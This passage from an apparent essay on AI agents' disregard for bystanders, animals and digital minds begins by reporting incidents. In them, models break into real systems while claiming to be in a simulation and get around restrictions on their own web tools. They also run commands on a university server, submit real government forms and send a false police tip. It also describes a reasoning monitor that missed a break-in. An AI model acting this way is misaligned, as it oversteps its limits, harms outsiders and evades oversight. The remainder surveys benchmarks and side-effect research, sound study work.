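Anthropic first blamed operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on those statements. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic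 concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the model was reckless about harm in pursuit of its task.

The models did show some concern for outsiders. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real, although in most reruns it carried on. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An agent indifferent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's sense would have stopped only if stopping helped with its task. The problem seems to be that a model's concern for others depends on whether it believes they are there, and the aim of finishing its task can bias that belief.

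In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so it's hard to know what they would do in a real environment. But Mythos 5's 80% rate suggests that such break-ins were rare more because the circumstances were rare than because the model usually refrained.

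### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious cases from more ordinary tasks. Some involved websites run by US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request.

The false police tip attracted the most attention. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model wrote that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank. Its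 instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

The message was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police the following week. The department called the delay unacceptable and objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone, but says further analysis might change its view.

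In other cases, the model was trying to finish a task after something had gone wrong. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on the university's server to complete its calculation. An unreleased research model lost the practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one. In a different test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting another confirmation page. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department didn't consider them.

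The table sets out who was on the receiving end and what the model got from each kind of action.

| Action | Who it affected | What the model gained |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on a server | A university | A finished calculation |
| Submitting a real form in place of a practice copy | A government agency | A finished exercise |
| Submitting a form it should have left unsent | A government agency | Nothing |
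| Obtaining data without paying the usual fee | A local government and a state agency | The data for its task |
| Getting around limits on its own web tools | Mainly Anthropic, which had set the limits | Web access that the limits would have blocked |
| Sending a false tip | The police, and potentially a victim's family | A finished example |

Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The company judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. Anthropic is assessing its own models here, though little came of the tip according to the police account as well. The cases come from evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often customers' agents do the same.

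### Power-seeking or disregard for bystanders

Persistence isn't the same as power-seeking. An agent seeking power would collect things useful for many later purposes. For instance, it might keep a way back into the university's server or open more accounts than its task required. Anthropic describes nothing like this in October. The models took what seemed necessary for their tasks, and the police tip gave Claude nothing it could use for anything else.

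Disregard for bystanders fits these cases better, although even that may overstate what Haiku 4.5 understood. To disregard the detectives, the model needed some awareness that they would read the form, and it may have treated the page as another exercise. If the message had got through, the effect on the detectives would have been the same either way. An agent that doesn't register the people affected by its work can waste their time or damage their property without any incentive to do so, so accidents like this are hard to predict from a theory of incentives.

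The Mythos 5 break-in is a better candidate for power-seeking, because the model went after money, accounts and access. This looks like what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, since the model sought useful things and didn't merely stand to benefit from them, but it doesn't look like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Each break-in involved one copy of a model working on its assigned exercise for between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Carlsmith's condition that an agent care about outcomes over a long enough period was met for getting a phone number, but not for anything like taking control of a country.

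Some of that modesty may come from the tasks. If an agent this persistent had five years to grow a company, it would have many more uses for money and access, and more people would stand in its way. This is an extrapolation, and an agent on a longer task might also be better at noticing whom it affects.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against treating evidence for one step of a path to catastrophe as evidence for the whole path. After an initial failure, the harm would still have to spread widely, people would have to fail to stop it, and they would have to be unable to recover. The malicious package reached fifteen systems, and these incidents did not test humanity's ability to recover.

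Anthropic's estimates of the danger have risen but remain low. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) reviewed the models that the company had deployed by that summer and put the risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 the company raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low. These ratings summarise expert judgement, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes.

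After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began to fix or remove training tasks that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. In Carlsmith's terms, it is restricting the models' options while trying to change their motives. When Anthropic tested its new blocking system on the October cases, the system stopped all of them. Another safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that nothing was real.

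## Would animals and digital minds fare as humans do?

Unlike the people harmed in those incidents, trout can't complain, and neither can software that nobody recognises as able to feel. How such beings fare depends on whose interests a powerful agent serves. It might serve no one's interests, only those of humans, or those of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have good or bad experiences.

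### If the agent cares about no one

Soares expects an indifferent AI to destroy the rest of life on Earth along with humanity. This could happen in a single takeover, or over decades as factories and solar panels replace habitats one after another.

Some people who care about animals doubt that the end of humanity would be bad for them. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) notes that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals a year, often after a fraction of their natural lifespan, and kill over 100 billion farmed fish. They argue that an AI with no use for meat would have no reason to run farms. If most farmed animals have lives worse than no life at all, the end of humanity would spare billions of animals a year from being born into such lives.

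Wild animals are far more numerous, so the conclusion depends heavily on their lives too. Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on wild animal welfare, is very uncertain whether those lives contain more good than bad, but he thinks it somewhat more likely that they contain more bad. One common reason for thinking so is early death. If a trout lays 1,000 eggs in her lifetime and the population is stable, on average two of her offspring survive to replace their parents and the other 998 die young. How much suffering this involves depends on how many die as eggs, before they can feel anything, and on how bad starving is for a fish a few days old. Nobody knows how to measure these things for most wild species.

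The dispute is therefore partly about what the AI would do to the biosphere, which animals are sentient and how good their lives are. But people who agreed on these facts could still disagree. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) scores a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. If 40 of every 100 animals in a valley are happy and 60 are unhappy, the total is −20 per 100 animals, so by this scoring an empty valley, which scores 0, would be better.

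Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture might prefer the empty valley if a few of the animals suffered that badly, even if 90 others were happy. Someone who thinks animals have a right not to be killed, or that a species is valuable in itself, might want to keep the valley as it is. Few people would apply this scoring to a human town, so anyone who applies it to trout has to explain why the two cases differ.

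### If the agent serves humans

In March 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a debate on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll probably go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Probably" meant a 70% chance, but Eckerström Liedholm put the chance at about 30%.

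Part of the gap comes from his definitions. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now. For animals, he requires that their good experiences outweigh their bad ones, and by a meaningfully better ratio than today's. If nothing changed, AGI would therefore have gone well for humans but not for animals. He uses a stricter standard for animals because he thinks they are badly off now. Someone who asked only whether animals would be no worse off might give a much higher figure.

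He starts from 50%, as someone with no information either way would, and mostly finds reasons to go lower. If AGI goes well for humans, he thinks developers will most likely have aligned it with something close to the average person's values today, which allow factory farming. If the AI then locked those values in, concern for animals would stop growing. He also thinks AGI may be only 5 to 25 years away, which leaves little time to change people's minds first. Animals have also received little attention in AI ethics. In a review he cites, only two of about 70 guidelines and policy documents explicitly mentioned animal welfare.

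He sees two ways things could still go well for animals. If values remain open to change, people with more wealth and leisure might come to care about more animals. Animals might also benefit by accident. Growing meat from cells could become cheaper than raising a whole animal to eat part of it, and farms would then close even if nobody cared about the animals. Wild animals may not benefit in a similar way, because people didn't breed them for a purpose that something cheaper could serve.

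Another contributor argued that we have no good reason to presume that preventing an AI takeover helps animals. Even if humanity eventually abolishes animal farming, farming would last longer than if an AI had disempowered the farmers. People would have to do enough good for wild animals to make up for those extra years of farming. The contributor thought nobody could say with any confidence whether they would, so the overall effect on animals is unknown, not necessarily bad.

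A third contributor expected most futures with AGI to be better for animals than the present, whether or not the AI was friendly to humans. But the contributor still expected AGI to be bad for animals on average, because someone might spread wildlife to other planets. The contributor put the chance of this at 0.1% or less for an AI outside human control, and at least ten times higher for a friendly one. A rare outcome can make the average negative if it is bad enough. For example, if 99 futures out of 100 are each worth 1 to animals and the last is worth −1,000, the average is about −9.

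That argument assumes that wild lives are bad on balance, and its author held it only tentatively. All these figures are personal guesses, and Eckerström Liedholm spent only a few days on his post. The debate is more useful for identifying what the answer depends on, especially whether human values keep changing and whether wildlife spreads beyond Earth.

### What human preferences do for a trout

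An AI that models human preferences protects animals only as far as humans care about them. Suppose it plans for the river valley by adding up what each option is worth to the town's 1,000 residents. The dam would save each resident $50 a year on electricity, and the average resident would give up $3 a year to keep the trout. The AI builds the dam because the total savings of $50,000 a year are more than the $3,000 residents would give up for the trout.

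Learning more about the residents would make the $3 estimate more accurate, but not necessarily higher. If there were twice as many trout, or each suffered twice as much, the total would change only if the residents cared about the difference. If 100 of the residents were anglers who would each pay $600, the trout would keep their river, but the anglers would catch them.

The result also depends on which human preferences the AI consults. Eckerström Liedholm notes that people express some concern for farmed and wild animals in surveys, but that their behaviour suggests many give very little weight to the suffering of factory-farmed animals. An AI that learned from what people buy would probably care less about hens than one that learned from surveys. An AI that tried to infer what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer might care more than either, depending on what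 those people would conclude.

*What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* notes that advanced AI could also offer people new options, such as meat grown from cells, animal bodies without brains, or animals engineered to enjoy life on a factory farm. An AI that served human tastes might pick any of these that was cheap enough. The essay predicts that AIs will eventually make such decisions themselves. If so, shaping their values before people hand over control could be the last chance to influence how future animals live.

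### The human record with other species

How humans have treated other species is fairly direct evidence of how an AI that serves humans would treat them, since it would act on human preferences. The same history offers only an analogy for how an AI that serves no one would treat them.

Soares pointed out that horses declined once cars could do their work. People keep many cattle because they want milk and beef. Many other species have declined because people cleared their habitat for something else, usually without wishing them harm. These cases fit the view that a being's fate depends on its usefulness, but its numbers and its welfare can move in opposite directions. A riding horse today may well live better than one that pulled a cart all day, even though there are fewer horses now. Farmed chickens are very numerous, but few people would think they live well.

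Sotala and Gloor discuss another writer's more hopeful view that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people farm animals intensively because it is the most efficient way to produce meat, and they would stop if something else became more efficient, much as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. This seems plausible for farming, but it offers less hope for animals whose habitat people want, because leaving them alone often costs more.

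People sometimes protect species they have no use for, and some hope an AI would preserve humans in the same way. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that human conservation is patchy and mixed up with people's other values. People campaign for pandas, for example, but not for the giant earwig. An AI with a similar urge to preserve humans might still change them, for instance by removing loneliness or music.

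The comparison has other limits. An AI doesn't need to eat animals, so the history of cattle may be a poor guide to what it would do for its own purposes. Humans evolved to feel empathy for one another, and some of it extends to animals. Sotala and Gloor point out that the evolutionary reasons for empathy may not apply to an AI with no rivals. But developers can at least try to build an AI that looks after other species, whereas nobody designed humans to do so.

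### What language models say about animals

Language models learn largely from human writing, and the views they express about animals resemble people's in some ways. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements that express speciesism, or discrimination based on species. In one, the speaker loves a new jacket because the pigskin is so soft. The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the statements about fur as wrong and 28% of those about meat, which roughly matches Western attitudes. The study had no human scores for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people would have classified more of the statements as wrong.

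Other tests by the same researchers did include human scores. On a questionnaire scored from 1 (least speciesist) to 7 (most speciesist), Americans averaged about 3.6 and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than either adults or children did. If a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental abilities, the models had no preference, while people still favoured the human. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental capacity than to species. That might help animals such as chimpanzees, but probably not those with less mental capacity, such as trout.

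Safety training may make models underrate animal minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models how much of a mind various things have. The models gave animals an average of 4.04 out of 10, while people gave them 6.25. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal that leads the models to refuse harmful requests, the score for animals rose to 5.59. The researchers suspect that training models not to claim consciousness also affects how the models rate other beings.

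AnimalHarmBench tests the advice that models give. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, the benchmark's designers combined 50 categories of animal with 50 question templates, on subjects from farming to pet care, and had three AI models judge the answers. A kind answer doesn't show how a model would act if treating animals kindly interfered with its task, so researchers have also begun to test agents.

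### What agents do when animals are in the way

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave ten models booking tools and requests from enthusiastic tourists. For a tourist who wanted an authentic spectacle in Seville, for example, the agent could book a bullfight or a flamenco show. An agent that chose at random would have avoided exploiting animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19% of the time.

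Because the test was designed so that the harmful option matched the request best, a low score partly reflects good service. The differences between activities are more informative. Across the ten models, the agents avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but an Orlando marine park only 1% of the time. They were generally more likely to avoid activities whose effects on animals had attracted more publicity, which is roughly what we would expect if models protect animals mainly where people have already objected. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cared about people, animals and places, every model's score rose, by 17 to 77 percentage points.

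HarvestBench is closer to the trout's situation, because it puts a price on sparing an animal. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, had models run two tractors that were bringing in corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it for nothing or go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel out of about 200. In one version, the instructions said that the crew's score would depend partly on whether it behaved morally, without defining what that meant. The other version didn't mention morality. The table shows how often eight of the models drove over the animals they met:

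| Model | Morality mentioned | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models almost never hit rocks, which would have damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. About a fifth of the detours required no extra fuel, and some models still drove over animals in those cases.

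The test estimates $W$, defined earlier as the weight an agent gives to a being's fate. For most of these models, that weight seems to depend on a few words in the instructions. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked also raised the rate at which models drove over animals, from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5, the ninth model, and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 drove over fewer than 1% of animals when the instructions said that the treatment of animals would affect the score.

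Some of the restraint extended to objects. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided 99% of the hay bales when its instructions mentioned morality, but flattened 99% of them otherwise. Most of the other models that spared animals drove over nearly all the bales, so they seemed to treat animals differently from objects. All nine models hit wild animals more often than farmed ones, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues think this is partly because farmed animals are worth something to their owners.

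The exercise was a game, and its instructions said that driving over an animal carried no penalty, so the rates don't predict what these models would do with a real tractor. DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes reasoned that killing an animal was acceptable because the situation was only a game. But an agent that mistakes a real situation for an exercise could reason the same way, as the security incidents suggest.

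### If the agent weighs every sentient being

The most modest proposal for improving on this is to give AI systems a basic concern for animals, so that they avoid harming animals when doing so requires little sacrifice. This would be enough to make the tractor swerve, but it might not stop the system by the river from building a valuable dam.

A more ambitious idea is for the AI to work out what all sentient beings, not just humans, would want if they knew and understood more, and then to act on that. Eckerström Liedholm mentions this proposal but warns that it could endanger humans, a worry sometimes called the "tyranny of the tiny". If a copepod, a tiny, very common crustacean, counted for a billionth of a person, then 8 billion billion copepods would count for as much as all of humanity. An agent that simply added up everyone's interests might treat human extinction as a minor loss if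 it made the ocean better for copepods.

Such an agent wouldn't necessarily protect the trout either. Trout eat insects, so an agent that gave much weight to insects might prefer a river without trout. If it concluded that the many young trout that starve suffer more than the survivors enjoy life, it might dry out the riverbed for the trout's own sake. The agent would then have to act on one side of the earlier disagreement about whether wild lives are worth living.

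Eckerström Liedholm hopes AI systems will take animal welfare into account without maximising it. He prefers general guidance to fixed rules such as never helping to plan a meal with meat, which users would dislike and which could teach a model the wrong lesson. His example of such guidance is the reference to animal welfare in Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. The advocacy group Animal Ethics argues in *Why current language models should align* that AI systems have no incentive to take animal suffering seriously if the principles guiding their training leave out animals' interests.

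*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI that supports "human and ecological flourishing". But a river ecosystem can flourish while most of its young fish starve, so this goal need not protect individual animals. The paper also proposes letting users and communities decide for themselves what flourishing means, so an animal's prospects would again depend on how much people cared about it.

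It is also unclear how well training can instill lasting concern for animals. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 artificial documents that associated being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. On ANIMA, a 26-question test developed from AnimalHarmBench, the model scored 77%, compared with 40% for a model trained on compassionate answers to users' questions. However, the first model had also seen about 27 times as much relevant text. Its advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of further training on unrelated subjects. Developers usually train a model much more than that before releasing it, although they could also use many more documents about compassion.

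### Beings the agent creates

The trout and the townspeople were there before the system and are in its way, but an agent might also create new beings because they are useful to it. The system by the river might create thousands of smaller programs to search for proofs, or robots to build the dam. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. If the same is true of robots, an agent with no objection to suffering might build robots that feel pain. They call components that suffer "suffering subroutines", a term from the writer Brian Tomasik.

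These beings might feel pain without much pleasure to balance it. According to a theory Sotala and Gloor cite, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An agent that only wanted its workers to obey might see little use for positive emotions.

An agent could create suffering subroutines because it cared only about humans, because it cared about no one, or because it was in a hurry. Bostrom has estimated that about $10^{14}$ potential lives are lost for each second that settling space is delayed. An agent that wanted as much happiness in the universe as possible, and took this estimate literally, might send out robots that suffered rather than spend time designing ones that didn't. So an agent that gave weight to every sentient being could still cause this kind of harm if it thought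 the benefits to others were large enough.

An agent could also cause harm by simulating other beings in order to understand them. To predict whether the townspeople would cut off its power, the system might simulate them in such detail that the simulated people were conscious. It could put them through one crisis after another and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". An agent might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth to learn how common intelligent life is elsewhere, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

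Turner's definition of catastrophe fits suffering subroutines poorly, because they may never have had any ability to get what they want, so the agent would have none to take away.

There could be an enormous number of digital minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support $10^{25}$ minds. If one in a trillion of them suffered, 10 trillion would suffer, about 60 times the number of farmed animals that people kill each year. Eckerström Liedholm later added to his forum post that almost all experiences after AGI might belong to simulated minds unlike either humans or animals. In that case, how well AGI went for animals would be only a small part of how well it went overall.

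All of this assumes that software can feel, and nobody knows what that would take. Sotala and Gloor observe that the simpler a system can be and still suffer, the more such systems an indifferent agent is likely to create. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, there may be far fewer. The evidence that trout can feel is much better. A committee of the US National Research Council argued that we should regard at least all vertebrates as capable of feeling pain.

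An AI model's rating of its own mind is weak evidence about whether it feels anything. Kim and colleagues raised the average rating that models gave their own minds from 2.17 to 7.04 out of 10 by adjusting one direction in the models' internal activity, so the rating seems to depend on how people have trained and adjusted the model.

People could also mistreat digital minds while trying to make AI safe. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine that in 2080 a company uses scans of thousands of volunteers to build Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Its engineers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years, some of which she spends in a state like dreaming or psychosis. Then they secretly place her in virtual worlds to see how she behaves. Standard safety methods include confining a system, watching it and changing its goals.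 Most people would consider it seriously wrong to do these things to a person without a very good reason.

Bradley and Saad argue for delaying such systems until people have resolved these problems. They don't claim that Emma's treatment would be typical, or that aligning such a system ethically is impossible. They count a system as deserving moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. In their story, most of the public ignores or rejects the idea that emulations are conscious, partly because people expect emulations to be very useful.

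## Can an agent protect beings whose preferences it does not model?

Designers can't ask a trout what it wants or list every being that might one day be in an agent's way. Turner's early research addressed a version of this problem in which people's preferences are unknown. His method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent a task and penalises it for changing its own ability to achieve other goals. The hope is that an agent that keeps its own options open will also leave other beings' options open.

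### The penalty and the pond

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, introduced the method. A follow-up by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), gives the agent this reward:

$$\text{score}(a) = R(a) - \lambda\,\frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{n}, \qquad d_i = \left|U_i(a) - U_i(\text{nothing})\right|$$

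Here $R(a)$ is the task reward for action $a$, and $n$ is the number of other goals on a list, called auxiliary goals. $U_i(a)$ is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ now, and $U_i(\text{nothing})$ is its attainable utility if it does nothing. The formula averages the size of the difference between these two utilities over the list, then multiplies the average by $\lambda$, the penalty weight.

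Suppose the system by the river has to run a power cable past a pond with fish in it. The system has three auxiliary goals, and only one of them, keeping the pond's water level high, depends on the pond. Draining the pond and laying the cable across the bed earns a reward of 10, but it changes the system's attainable value on the three goals by 0, −5 and 0, an average absolute change of about 1.67. A detour earns 7 and affects none of the auxiliary goals.

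| Penalty weight | Score for draining | Score for the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | Drain |
| 1 | 8.33 | 7 | Drain |
| 2 | 6.67 | 7 | Detour |

The system's choice changes at a weight of 1.8. The system has no goal of keeping the pond full and no information about fish. The fish survive because draining the pond would remove one of the system's options.

If none of the three goals depended on the pond, draining it would carry no penalty, and no weight would protect the fish. A longer list of goals doesn't necessarily help. If there are 30 goals and still only one depends on the pond, the average change falls to about 0.17, and the weight has to exceed 18. If the detour also changed ten of the other goals by 0.5 each, it would carry the same penalty as draining, and no weight would make it the better choice.

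The fish can also die when the goals cover the pond. Suppose the system has a pump that can refill the pond within an hour. Draining it might then lower the attainable value of the water-level goal by 0.1 instead of 5, so the penalty almost disappears. Turner and colleagues see this light penalty for easily reversed actions as an advantage of the formula. But refilling the pond restores the water level without bringing back the fish.

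### Gridworlds and SafeLife

In 2019 Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids, with 30 auxiliary goals that assigned random numbers to situations on the grid. In one test, the shortest route meant pushing a crate into a corner permanently. In another, it meant running into a person pacing back and forth, which removed them from the grid. An ordinary agent took the shortest route in both tests, but an agent with the penalty avoided both outcomes. It also passed three other tests, including one in which it had to let itself be switched off. In the crate test, five random goals were enough.

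The agent had no concept of a person. It presumably avoided the person for much the same reason it avoided the crate, because removing either would have made some situations unreachable. A trout on the grid should therefore have been as safe as a person. This is encouraging for animals, but it depends on a description of the world that includes every creature and on goals that cover all of that description.

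The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die or persist according to simple rules. The agent earned points for tasks such as creating grey cells, and the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed fragile green patterns. They did not tell the agent to protect these patterns, and its only auxiliary goal came from a network that compressed its observations into a single number.

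Depending on the task, the agent caused 28% to about 75% as much disturbance as an ordinary agent. It earned at least as much reward on three of the four tasks and less on the other. When the researchers raised the penalty weight far enough, it stopped moving. Adding more auxiliary goals didn't reliably help, which surprised them.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. In his 2022 thesis, Turner writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace attainable utilities with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models, and adjust the penalty's weight after each observed failure. One overseer could score harm to fish, but only if someone thought to include it.

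### Whose options the agent preserves

The interviewer on AXRP asked why the formula uses the robot's abilities, when a broken vase is bad because of what its owner can no longer do. Turner answered that a robot's possible actions are much easier to specify than a person's. He also argued that there is a limit to how much people can lose if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want.

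This argument is reasonable for the robot's owner, although the robot's abilities are an imperfect guide to the owner's, since it might be able to do things that a person can't. The argument is weaker for a bystander who can't give the robot instructions, and it doesn't apply to a trout. If the river turned acidic, the trout would die, but a machine would lose few options.

The choice of auxiliary goals raises a similar problem. Random goals about the position of every molecule would be useless, so Turner suggests using goals about recognisable objects, of the same kind as the main task. If the main task concerns cables and computers, such goals may never involve a pond.

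Turner worries less about a very powerful AI breaking vases than about it taking power from people. He has considered penalising large increases in an agent's ability to achieve its own main goal, though he doubted there was a clean way to do this. If his catastrophic convergence conjecture is right, such a penalty could protect people even if the agent has no model of what they want. It would do less for fish, because an agent needs very little power to drain a pond.

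### Methods that look at other beings' options

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, object that earlier work on side effects considered only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent instead considers how its actions affect others, including "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways". It doesn't need to know how many others there are or what they can do. It needs a set of value functions, each of which says how good a situation would be for someone or something, and a probability for each. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

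$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s'),$$

where $\alpha_2$ sets how much it cares about others. At the pond, suppose the system gives a 10% probability to a value function that scores a drained pond at −50 and a full one at 0. With $\gamma$ and $\alpha_2$ both at 1, draining is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the system takes the detour.

A more cautious version judges each outcome by the lowest score it gets from any value function with a probability above zero. The system would then spare the pond even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that something depends on it. But if an equally unlikely value function scored a full pond at −60, the system would drain the pond after all.

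In one experiment, two agents need the same key to finish their work. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. If the first gives the second's reward a weight of just over 1/90, it loses one point by returning the key, and the second scores −33. This resembles Christiano's view that very slight concern could be enough when helping takes little effort.

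Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to find realistic value functions, though they suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. With crowdsourcing, the people consulted might mention the town's water supply but forget the fish. The method doesn't require the agent to learn any particular being's preferences, but someone still has to guess what beings might want.

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes how a helper can assist another agent, called the leader, without guessing what it wants. If most goals benefit from having more options, as instrumental convergence suggests, the helper can assist the leader by increasing the number of states the leader can reach. The helper still has to know which agent is the leader and observe how it moves.

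In the experiments, a helper trained to give the leader more options held a door open for it, provided the helper looked far enough ahead. In a foraging game, a helper with this aim did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, helpers with this aim protected the leader better than helpers trained on its reward did. But when the leader's goal was at the end of a narrow corridor, a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because the corridor offered the leader few options.

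A trout that swims up a narrow stream to spawn could be in the same position, because a helper that counted reachable places might keep it in the lake. Fixed habits cause another problem, because the researchers measured the leader's choice in the foraging and tag games by how unpredictable its next move was. An animal equally likely to make any of four moves scores 2 bits, while one that always swims upstream scores 0 whether or not its river is healthy. The measure could therefore miss most of what such an animal could lose.

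### Helping one being at another's expense

These measures also depend on whose options the agent considers. In the experiments with a user and a bystander described earlier, an assistant that tried only to increase the user's empowerment often reduced the bystander's. Yang and colleagues examined how this happened in the worst layouts. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it.

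Adding bystanders' empowerment to the assistant's objective reduced this harm, but it requires the assistant to know every action open to each bystander. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when there are many bystanders. It would be even harder for a river full of animals. The measure isn't limited to people, since *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to it, explains that researchers developed it partly to study what living organisms might seek.

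Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop the idea behind the robot in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and propose a way to weigh many people's power at once. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. If $I_h$ is person $h$'s power, the total is

$$P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

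where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. With $\xi$ at 3, for example, taking away one person's last bit outweighs any gain, however large, to seven others who start with one bit each. The robot doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal, but it needs a model of how people would act for each goal they might have.

This robot, too, considers only humans. Suppose someone added trout, and a person can achieve 1,024 goals while a trout can achieve only two, so the person has 10 bits of power and the trout has 1. With $\xi$ at 1, an extra bit for the trout reduces the sum inside the logarithm by 512 times as much as an extra bit for the person. A rule designed to protect the weakest people could therefore give fish, and perhaps copepods, far higher priority than any human. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties in deciding who counts as human in very large settings,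 and deciding which other beings to count seems at least as hard.

The table compares what information each method needs and how an agent using it might treat three kinds of being. None of the experiments tested real people or animals, so the last three columns are mostly inferences.

| Method | What the agent must know about a being | Human bystander | Animal | Being it does not recognise as an agent |
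|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Nothing, but harming the being must affect an auxiliary goal | Some protection, and more if they can correct the agent | Some protection, if the goals cover its habitat | The same as for an animal |
| Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | What beings might want, but not which beings exist | Good protection, if the guesses are realistic | Depends on whether anyone thought of its needs | Possible, because even a river can have a value function |
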